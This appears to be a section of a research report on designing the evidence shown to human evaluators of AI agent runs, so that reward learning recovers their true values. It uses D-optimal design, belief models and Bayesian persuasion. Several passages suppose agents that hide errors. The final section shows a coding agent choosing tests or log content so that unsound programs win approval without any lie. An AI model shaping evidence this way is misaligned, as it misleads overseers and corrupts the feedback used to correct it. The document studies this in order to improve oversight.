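An evaluator's values are usually a matter of degree. Suppose an evaluator gives task completion a weight of *w*₁ and hidden errors a weight of *w*₂, which is probably negative. Let *x* list the differences between two options on these features. The difference in returns is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and the logistic choice model turns it into the probability *p* of preferring the first option. To keep the arithmetic simple, let β = 1.

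Fisher information measures how strongly the probability of an answer responds to small changes in the weights. For a single weight, it is the average squared slope of the log-probability:

I(*w*) = E[(d log P(answer | *w*) / d*w*)²]

With several weights it becomes a matrix, which for the logistic model takes three steps to find.

1. If the evaluator prefers the first option, the slope is (1 − *p*)*x*.
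2. If the evaluator prefers the second, the slope is −*px*.
3. Squaring both and weighting them by their probabilities gives *p*(1 − *p*)²*xx*ᵀ + (1 − *p*)*p*²*xx*ᵀ, which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*)*xx*ᵀ.

The term *xx*ᵀ, or *x* times its transpose, is the table of products of every pair of entries in *x*. The matrices from separate judgments can be added together. When there are many judgments, the inverse of the sum approximates the variances and covariances of the errors in the estimated weights.

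The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest, at one quarter, when the evaluator is indifferent. When the evaluator picks one option 97% of the time, the factor is only about 0.03, so it takes almost nine such judgments to match one made near indifference. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares lopsided choices to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability. But a close choice is informative only if the options differ. Two identical options also split evaluators evenly, but *x* is zero, so they add nothing to the matrix.

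To rank designs, the overseer has to reduce the matrix to one number, and D-optimal design uses the determinant. With two weights, the plausible values form an ellipse whose area is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant, so quadrupling the determinant halves the area. If the determinant is zero, the ellipse is infinitely long in some direction. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) explains that this happens because some change to the weights leaves the probability of every answer the same. This is the ambiguity described in the previous section, and the overseer can detect it before the first judgment by checking whether the determinant is zero.

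Other criteria suit other aims. A-optimal design minimises the sum of the variances of the weights, G-optimal design minimises the largest variance of any prediction, and V-optimal design minimises the variance of predictions that the overseer specifies in advance. Shen and colleagues prefer the determinant partly because it doesn't require a list of predictions. If the overseer's uncertainty is roughly Gaussian, Lindley's measure, the expected information gain, is half the logarithm of the factor by which the judgments multiply the determinant, so both give the same ranking.

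### From comparisons to evidence

Researchers who design comparisons normally define *x* as the real difference between the options. An overseer designing evidence can instead define *x* as the difference the evaluator believes exists, so the same pair of runs can have a different *x* depending on the evidence shown.

Suppose an agent completes its task in one run but hides errors, and fails in another run but hides nothing. An evaluator who sees only the output knows which run completed the task. If they think hidden errors are equally likely in both runs, then *x* = (1, 0). The full log shows both differences, so *x* = (1, 1). When the evaluator is nearly indifferent between the runs, each judgment adds about one quarter of *xx*ᵀ to the information matrix. The table gives the totals for different ways of dividing 100 judgments between the output-only and full-log displays.

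| Output alone | Full log | Rows of the information matrix | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | (25, 0), (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0 | 100 | (25, 25), (25, 25) | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | (25, 2.5), (2.5, 2.5) | 56.25 |
| 50 | 50 | (25, 12.5), (12.5, 12.5) | 156.25 |

With 100 judgments of the output, the overseer can estimate *w*₁ with a standard error of 0.2, but learns nothing about *w*₂. With 100 judgments of the full log, the overseer can estimate the sum *w*₁ + *w*₂ equally well, but not how much each weight contributes. If the sum is zero, the evaluator may care about neither feature, or may care a great deal about both in opposite directions. With 50 judgments of each, the overseer can estimate *w*₁ from the output judgments and subtract it from the sum estimated from the full-log judgments to get *w*₂. The standard errors are then about 0.28 for *w*₁ and 0.4 for *w*₂.

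Showing evaluators the full log for this one comparison is not enough to learn their weights, because completion and hidden errors always occur together. For example, one evaluator might have weights of (1, −1) on completion and hidden errors, and another (4, −4). If both see the full log, each evaluator's weights cancel out, and each picks the completed run 50% of the time. If both see only the output, the first picks it 73% of the time and the second 98%. The evaluators know more about the runs when they see the full log, but the overseer learns less about the evaluators from their choices.

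The overseer can get the same determinant without withholding anything. Another fully disclosed comparison, in which both runs complete the task but only one hides errors, has *x* = (0, 1). Fifty judgments of that comparison and fifty of the original full log also give a determinant of 156.25. Varying the evidence is most useful when such cases are hard to find, for example because the agent hides errors only when it is forcing a task through. The overseer should then treat judgments of the output alone as measurements of the evaluator, not as verdicts on the agent.

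For any two displays with believed differences *a* and *b*, which receive *n* and *m* judgments near indifference, the determinant is:

(*nm* / 16) × (*a*₁*b*₂ − *a*₂*b*₁)²

The first factor is largest when the overseer splits the judgments equally, but a 60–40 split still gives 150 in the example. To minimise the sum of the two variances instead, the overseer would assign about 59 judgments to the output and 41 to the log.

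The second factor depends on how much the evaluator's beliefs differ between the two displays. If evaluators who see only the output are slightly more suspicious of the successful run, so that *x* = (1, 0.3), the determinant for an even split falls to about 77. If they assume that the successful run hid errors and the failed one did not, the output gives them the same beliefs as the log, and the determinant is zero. An overseer unaware of these suspicions would still calculate 156.25, and in the milder case would mistake *w*₁ + 0.3*w*₂ for *w*₁.

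A common numerical fix can hide a zero determinant. Shen and colleagues describe a Bayesian version of D-optimal design that adds a term for the overseer's prior knowledge, which prevents the determinant from being zero. If this term is the identity matrix, 100 judgments of the full log give a determinant of 51, even though everything the overseer knows about how the sum divides comes from the prior. It is safer to also check the determinant without this term.

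### Designing before the values are known

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) depends on the weights the overseer wants to learn. For example, an evaluator with weights (2, −2) who sees only the output picks the completed run 88% of the time, and each of those judgments carries less than half the information assumed in the table. This lowers the determinant for an even split from 156.25 to about 66.

Shen and colleagues handle this by using the current best estimate of the probabilities and updating it after each round. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) instead choose all the questions in advance. They consider a person picking the best of K options, where the information matrix is the covariance of the options' features, weighted by how likely the person is to choose each option. They set every choice probability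 to 1/K. With two options, the matrix is then a quarter of *xx*ᵀ, which is the most information a judgment could provide. People with strong views will provide less, even if those views average out across the population.

Schacht and colleagues tested the method on a system that learns a user's taste in generated images. GPT-4.1-mini played the user and picked whichever of four images was closest to a given style, such as noir or watercolour. After training on these choices, the system predicted about 60% of new ones, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy held up fairly well when the number of training sessions fell from 50 to 10, but dropped when the questions were randomly generated. The study is closer to evidence design than most, because the system created images to be informative instead of picking pairs from an existing pool.

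### Batches, annotators and costs

Evaluators usually work in parallel, so an overseer has to choose many questions at once. Fifty questions that each look excellent on their own may all measure the same thing. The determinant accounts for this overlap, because repeated measurements of the same combination of weights add less and less to the determinant's logarithm.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses this property to select batches. Its algorithm collects pairs of runs until labelling them all would raise the determinant by a set factor. It then adds comparisons one at a time, each time choosing the one that increases the determinant most, and stops early if the determinant reaches the value that labelling every pair once would give. Because of the diminishing returns, this greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the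 largest possible gain in the logarithm of the determinant for a given number of comparisons. In a simulation where an agent balances a pole on a cart, the algorithm performed at least as well as versions without the design step and needed far fewer preferences. The researchers generated these preferences from the task's reward function.

An overseer deciding which ten of a hundred log entries to show has about 17 trillion options. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) studies how to choose ten of a hundred answers for a person to rank, which allows the same number of selections. Its algorithm looks for the D-optimal mixture by examining a random sample of at most 100,000 selections at each step. On two collections of search results, it produced more accurate rankings than choosing selections at random.

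Overseers can also choose whom to ask. Liu and colleagues describe methods that give each annotator *j* their own consistency β*ⱼ*, which makes the information from a judgment β*ⱼ*² × *p*(1 − *p*)*xx*ᵀ. On a close comparison, an annotator with β = 2 provides sixteen times as much information as one with β = 0.5. But when the returns differ by 4, the more consistent annotator picks the better option 99.97% of the time and provides only about a twentieth as much information as the less consistent one. It therefore makes sense to choose the comparison and the annotator together, and Liu and colleagues describe a D-optimal method for doing so. They also note that many methods assume an annotator is equally reliable on every topic. A more basic problem is that β represents only consistency. If two annotators disagree because their values differ, the overseer has to decide whose values to estimate,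 since no design criterion can determine that.

The best mixture depends on how long each judgment takes. If judging an output takes one minute and judging a full log takes three, an overseer with 100 minutes gets the largest determinant in the two-feature example by spending half the time on each, which allows 50 judgments of outputs and about 17 of logs.

### Experiments with choosing comparisons

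Shen and colleagues tested eight methods for choosing which pairs of answers to compare when training a reward model. They used prompts from Anthropic's datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, and answers from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, a method picked between 125 and 1,000 comparisons from a pool of 20,000, and existing reward models supplied the preferences. Reward models learned fastest and varied least between runs with two versions of D-optimal design, one of which took earlier judgments into account. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining worked better. Allowing comparisons between answers to different prompts also helped every method, most of all the one that picked the most uncertain comparisons.

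Zhao and Jun reached a less favourable conclusion about D-optimal design. They trained a simple linear reward model on Anthropic's human preference data in rounds of 50 labels and averaged the results over 50 runs. D-optimal selection did well early on, then stalled. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs where the model's predictions are least certain, started slowly but finished close to Zhao and Jun's own method. Their method was the most accurate throughout.

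Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to D-optimal selection not using the labels it collects, but the version they describe does weight pairs by the current estimate, which depends on those labels. Another of their arguments, based on their aim of predicting which answer in each pair people prefer, explains the stall better. Suppose the estimated difference between two answers is 3, give or take 2, and between two others it is 0.1, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but its sign is already clear. D-optimal selection tries to reduce imprecision whether or not the sign is clear, so it can keep collecting labels for pairs where the preferred answer is already known. Zhao and Jun's method instead picks the pair whose margin of error extends furthest past zero.

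This can save many labels. Zhao and Jun analyse a case with *d* unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small difference of ε and the rest have a clear winner. The number of labels needed is proportional to *d*/ε² for a method based on G-optimal design and to *d* + 1/ε² for theirs. With 100 pairs and a difference of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

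An overseer who wants to predict verdicts on a fixed set of cases should take this seriously. But to set policy for new situations, an overseer may want to know how much evaluators mind hidden errors. That requires the size of the weights as well as the sign of each comparison, so it is still useful to keep reducing imprecision.

Zhao and Jun's simulated data also show the danger of selecting pairs because their answers are uncertain. They created 100 pairs described by 15 features and made 40 of the pairs hard to call. Apart from a small component along the true weights, the hard pairs all differed in the same direction. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on them and learned little about the other directions, so it ended with far fewer pairs it could call with confidence than any other method.

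In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether selecting comparisons works better than choosing them at random in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method first selected the prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted difference in quality. It had no consistent advantage over random choice across four models with up to 7 billion parameters and AI judges ranging from a small classifier to GPT-5, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The main exception was Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness, where random choice sometimes caused the model's general abilities to collapse and their method did not.

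*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) got much better results with a similar preference for large differences in quality. The system collected answers from 30 language models and used an ensemble of reward models to estimate each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. It then sent one pair of answers per prompt to an AI judge. Models trained on the resulting data matched or outperformed models trained on conventionally selected data, with as little as one sixth of the annotations.

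Differences in how varied the answers were may explain much of the disagreement. Oh and colleagues drew all their candidates from the model they were training, and they suspect that almost any pair from such a pool is useful. Melikidze and colleagues' pool included both very good and very bad answers, so a selection method could help more. If so, a selection method may also help more in choosing evidence than in choosing among similar answers, since an output and a full log can give evaluators quite different beliefs.

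Both teams measured how good the trained model became, not how well it learned an annotator's values. A model can learn what to imitate from a pair with an obvious winner, but because *p*(1 − *p*) is small, the annotator's choice reveals little about how they weigh competing considerations.

None of these experiments varied what annotators saw. Zhao and Jun reused stored labels from Anthropic's data, while Thekumparampil and colleagues reused the rankings that came with their search collections and also simulated feedback. The remaining studies took their preferences from reward models, language models or formulas. A stored label records a person's response to one particular display, so it can't show how that person would have judged the case after seeing a log or a test result. Testing the two-feature calculation would require new judgments. Researchers could randomly assign evaluators to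 see the output, the full log or a mixture of the two for the same pairs of runs, calculate the determinants beforehand, and check whether the group with the highest determinant also gives the best predictions of judgments on new cases.

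## How evaluators interpret what is shown and what is left out

The two-feature calculation gives the right weights only if the overseer knows what evaluators conclude from the output alone. The fourth premise, that overseers know this well enough, is demanding because evaluators respond to what is missing as well as to what they see. Someone reading five test results may assume they are a fair sample of the tests the agent ran, or may wonder why the overseer picked those five.

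What people already believe about an agent affects how they judge it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming changed both what people believed about an agent's capabilities and which behaviour they preferred. It also shows, in theory and in simulations, that training on preferences from people with mistaken beliefs about the agent can lead to worse behaviour.

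### Readers who notice the selection

Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study an algorithm that picks a few facts about a case to show a busy person, such as a manager reading job applications. The algorithm and the person both want an accurate decision. Guo and Spiess compare two kinds of reader, who both know how common each fact is and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. A naive reader considers only the facts on display. A sophisticated reader also knows the selection rule and considers why it picked those facts:

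Naive: P(case | facts shown)

Sophisticated: P(case | facts shown, and the rule chose to show them)

In Guo and Spiess's first example, the overseer can show only one of two features. Suppose the features are whether an agent suppressed an error (0 or 1) and how many files it deleted (0 or 9), with all four combinations equally likely. The overseer adds the two numbers and shows the error entry if the sum is odd or the file count if it is even.

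| Error suppressed | Files deleted | Sum | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Files deleted: 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Error suppressed: 1 |
| 0 | 9 | 9 | Error suppressed: 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | Files deleted: 9 |

Each display occurs in only one case, so a sophisticated reader can always work out the missing number. A naive reader who sees the error entry still thinks zero and nine deleted files are equally likely, so they guess 4.5, for a squared error of 20.25. When they see the file count, they guess 0.5 for the error entry, for a squared error of 0.25. Their average squared error is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the overseer had always shown the file count. With any odd number B in place of 9, the average is (B² + 1)/8, which grows without limit as B increases, even though the sophisticated reader makes no error under the same rule.

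The opposite mistake, designing for a naive reader when the reader is sophisticated, can leave avoidable errors. If both features can be 0 or 9, a naive reader does best when the overseer always shows the same one, which leaves an average error of 20.25. A sophisticated reader has the same average error under that rule. They would make no errors if the overseer showed the first feature when the two matched and the second when they differed. In this model, a sophisticated reader does at least as well on average as a naive one under any rule. An overseer who doesn't know which kind of reader they have can therefore limit the worst case by designing for the naive one.

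### Finding the best selection

Designing for naive readers is also much easier. A naive reader draws the same conclusion from a display whatever the selection rule, so the overseer can take each case separately, try every permitted selection, and keep the best. With 100 log entries and a limit of three shown, there are 166,751 selections to try per case. If that limit stays fixed, the number of selections grows polynomially with the length of the log.

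When the reader is sophisticated, the overseer can't decide what to show in each case separately. The reader's best guess after seeing a display is an average over all the cases in which the rule produces that display, so changing what the overseer shows in one case changes what the reader infers from the same display in other cases. Choosing a rule therefore amounts to sorting cases into groups that share a display. Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best rule is NP-hard even when every feature is binary and the overseer can show only one. An efficient algorithm for this problem would yield efficient algorithms for every problem in the class NP, which includes many scheduling and routing problems.

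The proof starts from the problem of dividing a set of points into two groups so that the points lie as close as possible to their group's average, which is known to be NP-hard. With *d* binary features and room to show only one, there are 2*d* + 1 possible displays. The proof adds special cases that each need their own display, leaving two displays for the remaining cases. Each remaining case represents one point, so the best way to assign these cases to the two displays is also the best way to divide the points.

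For naive readers, the best selection is sometimes very simple. Suppose each log entry is either normal (0) or abnormal (1), the entries are independent, and entry *i* is abnormal with probability *pᵢ*. A naive reader guesses *pᵢ* for every hidden entry, so the total squared error is:

Error = sum over hidden entries of (*xᵢ* − *pᵢ*)²

Showing an entry removes its term, so the overseer should show the entries with the largest terms, which are the most surprising ones. For an entry that is abnormal 5% of the time, the term is about 0.9 when it is abnormal and 0.0025 when it is normal. An overseer who had to pick the same entries for every run would instead favour those whose chance of being abnormal is closest to 50%, because they are the hardest to guess in advance.

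Suppose a run has 1,000 entries, each with a 10% chance of being abnormal, and the overseer can show 50. Guo and Spiess's formulas for long lists give an average error per entry of about 0.086 for a fixed selection. Showing the most surprising entries reduces the error to 0.050 for a naive reader and 0.045 for a sophisticated one. The sophisticated reader gains more because they also learn from which entries are left out. If the overseer shows the first 50 abnormal entries in order, any entry skipped before the last one shown must be normal.

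This rule gives naive readers the best possible guess about each entry but a poor estimate of the total. The run contains about 100 abnormal entries. A naive reader sees 50 of them and expects 10% of the other 950 entries to be abnormal too, for a total of 145. If the reader compares this run with one they know to be flawless, an overseer who assumes they estimated 100 will overestimate by 45% how much they mind each abnormal entry. A selection that informs people well can therefore be bad for learning their values, unless the overseer accounts for how they interpret it.

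When features are related, even a true and relevant fact can mislead a naive reader. Suppose two alarms never go off together, and it is equally likely that the first went off, the second did, or neither did. If neither went off, telling a naive reader that the first stayed silent raises the probability they assign to the second from 1/3 to 1/2. Their total squared error rises from 2/9 to 1/4, so it would have been better to show nothing. This is compatible with Blackwell's ordering, which applies to averages over all cases and assumes readers use everything they know. A sophisticated reader who knows that the overseer always reports an alarm that went off would correctly infer from the same report that neither did.

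### Ten features or forty-three

Guo and Spiess tested their methods on survey data about 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. An algorithm showed simulated readers some of 43 characteristics of a home, such as its size and type. The readers then estimated the remaining characteristics and the price, which was always hidden and counted for half of the score. They knew the averages and correlations in the data and used them to update their estimates. The results below are for naive readers, with errors scaled so that showing nothing gives an error of 1.

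| Characteristics shown | Error |
|---|---|
| The same ten for every home, chosen one by one to work well together | 0.385 |
| The ten furthest from average for each home | 0.460 |
| Ten chosen one by one for each home | 0.160 |
| All 43 | 0.236 |
| Chosen one by one for each home until no addition helped (median 25) | 0.132 |

Showing ten well-chosen characteristics worked better than showing all 43. The simple rule of showing whichever characteristics are furthest from average did worse than a good fixed list, because it ignores correlations and treats all deviations as equally important.

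Guo and Spiess attribute the poor result from showing all 43 characteristics to the noise that weakly relevant ones add to the price estimate. But the algorithm also had access to the price, which gave it an advantage that no list of characteristics could match. It scored each possible addition by how close it would bring the reader's estimates to the actual price, so if a home was unusually cheap for its size, it could show the features that made the home look cheap. An overseer who knows what an agent did could use the same method to give evaluators accurate beliefs about the agent's actions. The method wouldn't work for learning the evaluators' values, because the overseer wouldn't know in advance which verdict to steer them towards.

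The exercise also shows that drawing conclusions from how evidence was selected can make readers less accurate. Guo and Spiess simulated readers who did this using a bell-curve model of the housing market. On artificial homes generated from that model, these readers had a lower error than naive readers when the algorithm chose one characteristic per home (0.341 against 0.422). On the real homes their error was higher (0.439 against 0.392), probably because the real market doesn't follow the model. People who ask why an overseer omitted something can likewise reach the wrong answer if they misjudge what usually happens.

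No people took part in the exercise, and Guo and Spiess expect real readers to be a mixture of the two types. An overseer does not need to know the mixture if they show the same kinds of evidence in every case or choose at random. Readers then cannot infer anything about an item's content from its absence, so both types reach the same conclusions. Evaluators will usually know less about each case, as the fixed list in the table shows, but the overseer can better predict what they believe, which may matter more for learning values. Evaluators also have to know how the overseer chose the evidence. Otherwise, a suspicious evaluator may read something into an item's absence when it was left out by chance.

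### What a wrong belief model costs

The two-feature example shows how much can go wrong when the overseer misjudges what an evaluator infers about hidden errors. In it, the completed run hides errors and the failed run hides nothing. The evaluator gives completion a weight of 1 and hidden errors a weight of −2. The overseer assumes that someone who sees only the output thinks hidden errors are equally likely in both runs, but this evaluator suspects that an agent that completed the task cut corners.

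| Display | Difference the overseer assumes | Difference the evaluator believes | Difference in expected return | Prefers the completed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output alone | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 50% |
| Full log | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 − 2 = −1 | 27% |

The overseer takes the 50% to mean that completion has no value. The 27% implies that the weights on completion and hidden errors add up to −1, so the overseer assigns all of that to hidden errors. The overseer therefore estimates a weight of 0 for completion and −1 for hidden errors, when the true weights are 1 and −2.

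Suppose an agent can complete a task with a 40% risk of hidden errors. The evaluator would want it to go ahead, since 1 − 0.8 is still positive. An agent trained on the estimate would refuse, and would have no reason to complete even a risk-free task.

In general, if the evaluator's suspicion raises the believed difference in hidden errors from 0 to *s*, the overseer's estimates are:

ŵ₁ = w₁ + *s*w₂ and ŵ₂ = (1 − *s*)w₂

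With *s* = 0.8, the estimate becomes (−0.6, −0.4), and the overseer concludes that the evaluator dislikes completed tasks.

Collecting more judgments makes the overseer more confident in the wrong answer. With 5,000 judgments of each display, the standard errors fall to about 0.03 and 0.04, but the estimates still centre on 0 and −1. The overseer can't detect the error from the model's fit, because two weights can fit any two frequencies exactly. Fisher information doesn't help either, because the overseer calculates it from the same mistaken assumption.

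Evaluators may also fill gaps without averaging over possibilities. Guo and Spiess describe a reader who imagines the most likely version of the case and treats it as certain. In the installation example, such a reader might think there is a 25% chance that a silent log conceals a failed CUDA installation. They would still treat the agent as having stopped after the drivers, and would prefer the silent log to a visible failure 92% of the time, however much they hate concealment. An overseer who knows about the 25% but assumes that the reader averages would calculate that the reader values a hidden failure at 1, the same as stopping. Since a visible failure is worth −4, the reader would seem to give the agent five points for hiding the error.

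Errors in the choice model can be just as harmful. In *Human irrationality* (2021), a learner inferred the rewards of simulated people with various biases from their actions in random decision problems and a driving task. Whether the learner knew the type of bias mattered far more than which bias it was. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see far enough ahead to notice a more distant one. A learner that assumes ordinary noisy choice concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger, even though the person never considered it.

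### Separating values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an overseer cannot learn an evaluator's values, beliefs and biases all at once from behaviour alone, however many judgments the overseer collects. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, the process that turns rewards into behaviour, biases included. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*). Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a possible planner that produces that behaviour whatever the rewards are.

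Suppose an evaluator picks the hidden failure over the visible one only 3% of the time. They might hate concealment and usually choose what they like, or love concealment and usually choose what they dislike. In the logistic model, reversing the sign of β and of every return leaves each probability unchanged, so both explanations make the same predictions for every comparison under every display, and no selection rule can distinguish them. Amin and Singh's learner could resolve its uncertainty by building new environments, but only because they assumed that the agent acted optimally.

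Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Any planner and reward function that fit a person's behaviour are enough to compute that behaviour. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour. One gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and adds a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. On this account, nobody ever makes a mistake.
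3. Reversing both the true planner and the true reward function adds only a few symbols to the program. Simplicity therefore can't tell an evaluator who hates concealment from one who loves it.
4. The sensible pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Irrelevant numbers, for example, seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

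The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann present the fourth as a conjecture and support it partly with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational, both within and between cultures. But the third step is enough to defeat the appeal to simplicity, because an observer who relies on simplicity still can't tell a person's values from their exact opposite.

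Evaluators' answers to questions about what they value are more behaviour for the overseer to interpret. The answers help only if the overseer assumes that people know what they value and report it honestly. That assumption is often reasonable, though Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even the order of the questions can change how people describe their values.

The earlier results on identifiability still hold under their assumption that β is positive. But the overseer has to supply that assumption, because no judgment could have confirmed it.

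### Assumptions about simple cases

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add what they call normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People infer one another's preferences all the time and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people already share such assumptions. They hope that, given a few of these assumptions, the rest can be inferred from data.

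An overseer could make the modest assumption that people err only at random when a case is simple and they can see all of it. In the two-feature example, the overseer could add a fully disclosed comparison between two runs that both complete the task, only one of which hides errors. The estimate of (0, −1) predicts that the evaluator will choose the run that hides errors 27% of the time, but they actually choose it 12% of the time, so something in the overseer's model must be wrong.

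The overseer can then work backwards, first learning the evaluator's values from the cases where their beliefs were not in doubt. The 12% implies a weight of −2 on hidden errors, and combining this with the 27% for the full log gives completion a weight of 1. The overseer can then use the 50% for the output alone to infer the evaluator's suspicion, *s*. Solving 1 − 2*s* = 0 gives *s* = 0.5.

This works only if the weights are the same in simple and difficult cases. If people forgive hidden errors more readily when the agent was forcing through a hard task, the overseer will overestimate both how much they value completion and how suspicious they are. The overseer also has to find cases that really are simple, and evaluators may be systematically biased even in those.

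### Being approximately right

An overseer may not need to know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if the true beliefs leave no ambiguity about the returns, a small error in the belief matrix changes the inferred returns by at most a multiple of that error. The multiple depends on how much the evaluator's beliefs differ between displays, and it can be very large when those beliefs are nearly the same.

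In the two-feature example, if the overseer assumes *s* = 0 when the truth is 0.05, the estimate is (0.9, −1.9), close to the true (1, −2). Now suppose the evaluator is so suspicious that *s* = 0.95, and the overseer assumes 0.9. The output alone then gives a difference of −0.9, and the full log gives −1. The overseer attributes this gap of 0.1 to a difference in belief of 0.1, when the real difference was 0.05, and so arrives at (0, −1), the same wrong estimate that a mistake of 0.5 produced earlier. The theorem is therefore most useful to an overseer who already has displays that produce clearly different beliefs.

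*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about models of how people act. Arbitrarily small errors in such a model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. But if the probabilities of a person's actions satisfy a condition called log-concavity, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. In experiments with several biases and environments, the inferred rewards consistently improved as the model came closer to the person's behaviour. This supports efforts to improve these models, although the experiments concerned demonstrations of behaviour, not judgments of evidence.

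### Covering an unknown belief model

Even to be approximately right, the overseer must know roughly which features evaluators think about. Lang and Forré propose a method that doesn't require this knowledge. The overseer uses a substitute model with its own features. The substitute covers the true model if, for any values the evaluator might hold, some weights on the substitute's features reproduce both the evaluator's judgments and the true returns of all runs. Lang and Forré prove that if the substitute covers the true model and leaves no ambiguity of its own, any weights that fit the judgments will give the correct returns.

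For example, an evaluator may dislike all suppressed messages equally, while the overseer's model has separate features for suppressed warnings and suppressed errors. The overseer's model covers the evaluator's because it can give both features the same weight. A model with a single feature for both would not cover the model of an evaluator who cared only about errors.

Adding features makes coverage more likely but can add ambiguity. Lang and Forré imagine a robot hand that has to press a button on a grid of four squares while an evaluator watches from below and can't see height. If the model allows different rewards for a situation and its mirror image, adding a point to one and subtracting a point from the other doesn't change any judgment. The ambiguity disappears if the overseer assumes that mirror images are worth the same. An overseer who wants to cover many possible evaluators therefore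 needs more varied evidence or more assumptions.

Nobody could write out all the features people might care about, so Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activations of a large AI model instead. Earlier research found that weighted sums of these activations often correspond to human concepts.

1. One version of the AI model reads what the evaluator saw.
2. The overseer finds the weights on its activations that best predict the evaluator's judgments.
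3. Another version reads the full record of a run, and the overseer applies the same weights to its activations to estimate what the run is really worth to the evaluator.

The version of the AI model used in the first step has to miss whatever the evaluator misses. This is plausible when the display lacks the information, and both steps can then use the same model. It is much harder when the display shows the flaw but the evaluator doesn't understand it. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, since a model might answer as a person would while its activations still represent the flaw.

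The evaluator also has to notice each kind of flaw at least some of the time. Suppose they give a working program 3 points without noticing its security vulnerability. If they never notice vulnerabilities, their scores are compatible with a vulnerability having any value to them, even a positive one. But if they notice one in an otherwise similar program and give that program −5, a vulnerability must be worth −8 to them, so the first program is really worth −5 too. The overseer can work this out as long as they know which vulnerability the evaluator noticed and which the evaluator missed.

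The guarantee is weaker for comparisons than for scores. Comparisons leave a constant unknown, which is harmless only if the feature strengths add up to the same total in every run, and activations generally don't. Lang and Forré also leave open what happens when a model covers the true one only approximately, and they have not tested the method. They suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose features and beliefs the researchers know, which could show whether the method recovers known values. Finding out whether an AI model misses the same things people do would require a study with people.

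## Evidence shaped by a party with other aims

The fifth premise is that whoever shapes the evidence wants accurate judgments. An overseer with a good model of evaluators' beliefs could use that model to inform them or to steer them towards a verdict it prefers. Other parties shape the evidence too. A coding agent decides what reaches its log, a developer may decide which test results to publish, and both can gain from a favourable verdict. Either can change the verdict without lying, just by influencing which true facts come out, even if the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows what that party wants.

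### A truthful prosecutor

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to run and whom to question, but must report the full outcome honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

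Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. A conclusive investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and a share *x* of the innocent:

P(guilty | incriminating result) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*)

This stays at one half or above as long as *x* is at most 3/7. With *x* = 3/7, the result is incriminating in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. The judge convicts in all of those cases, and half of the people convicted are innocent.

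No other investigation can get the judge to convict in more than 60% of cases. The judge's estimates of the probability of guilt must average 30% across all possible results, because evidence that makes guilt look more likely in some cases must make it look less likely in others. If the judge convicts in a share C of cases, and thinks guilt is at least 50% likely in each, those cases contribute at least 0.5C to the average. So 0.5C can't exceed 0.3, and C can't exceed 0.6.

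The judge gains nothing from this investigation. They reach the right verdict 70% of the time, the same as if they had acquitted everyone.

A coding agent that picks its own tests could do the same. Suppose 30% of its programs are sound, and an evaluator approves any program with at least a 50% chance of being sound. If the agent chooses tests that every sound program passes, along with three in seven of the unsound ones, it wins approval for 60% of its programs, even though every pass it reports is real. An overseer who assumes the evaluator knew which programs were sound might conclude from the unsound ones approved that the evaluator doesn't much mind bad code. In fact, this evaluator considers approving an unsound program exactly as bad as rejecting a sound one.

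Stricter evaluators get better evidence from an agent that tailors its tests to them. If an evaluator approves only programs with at least a 75% chance of being sound, the agent needs tests that only one in seven unsound programs can pass. It then gets 40% of its programs approved, and a quarter of those are unsound.

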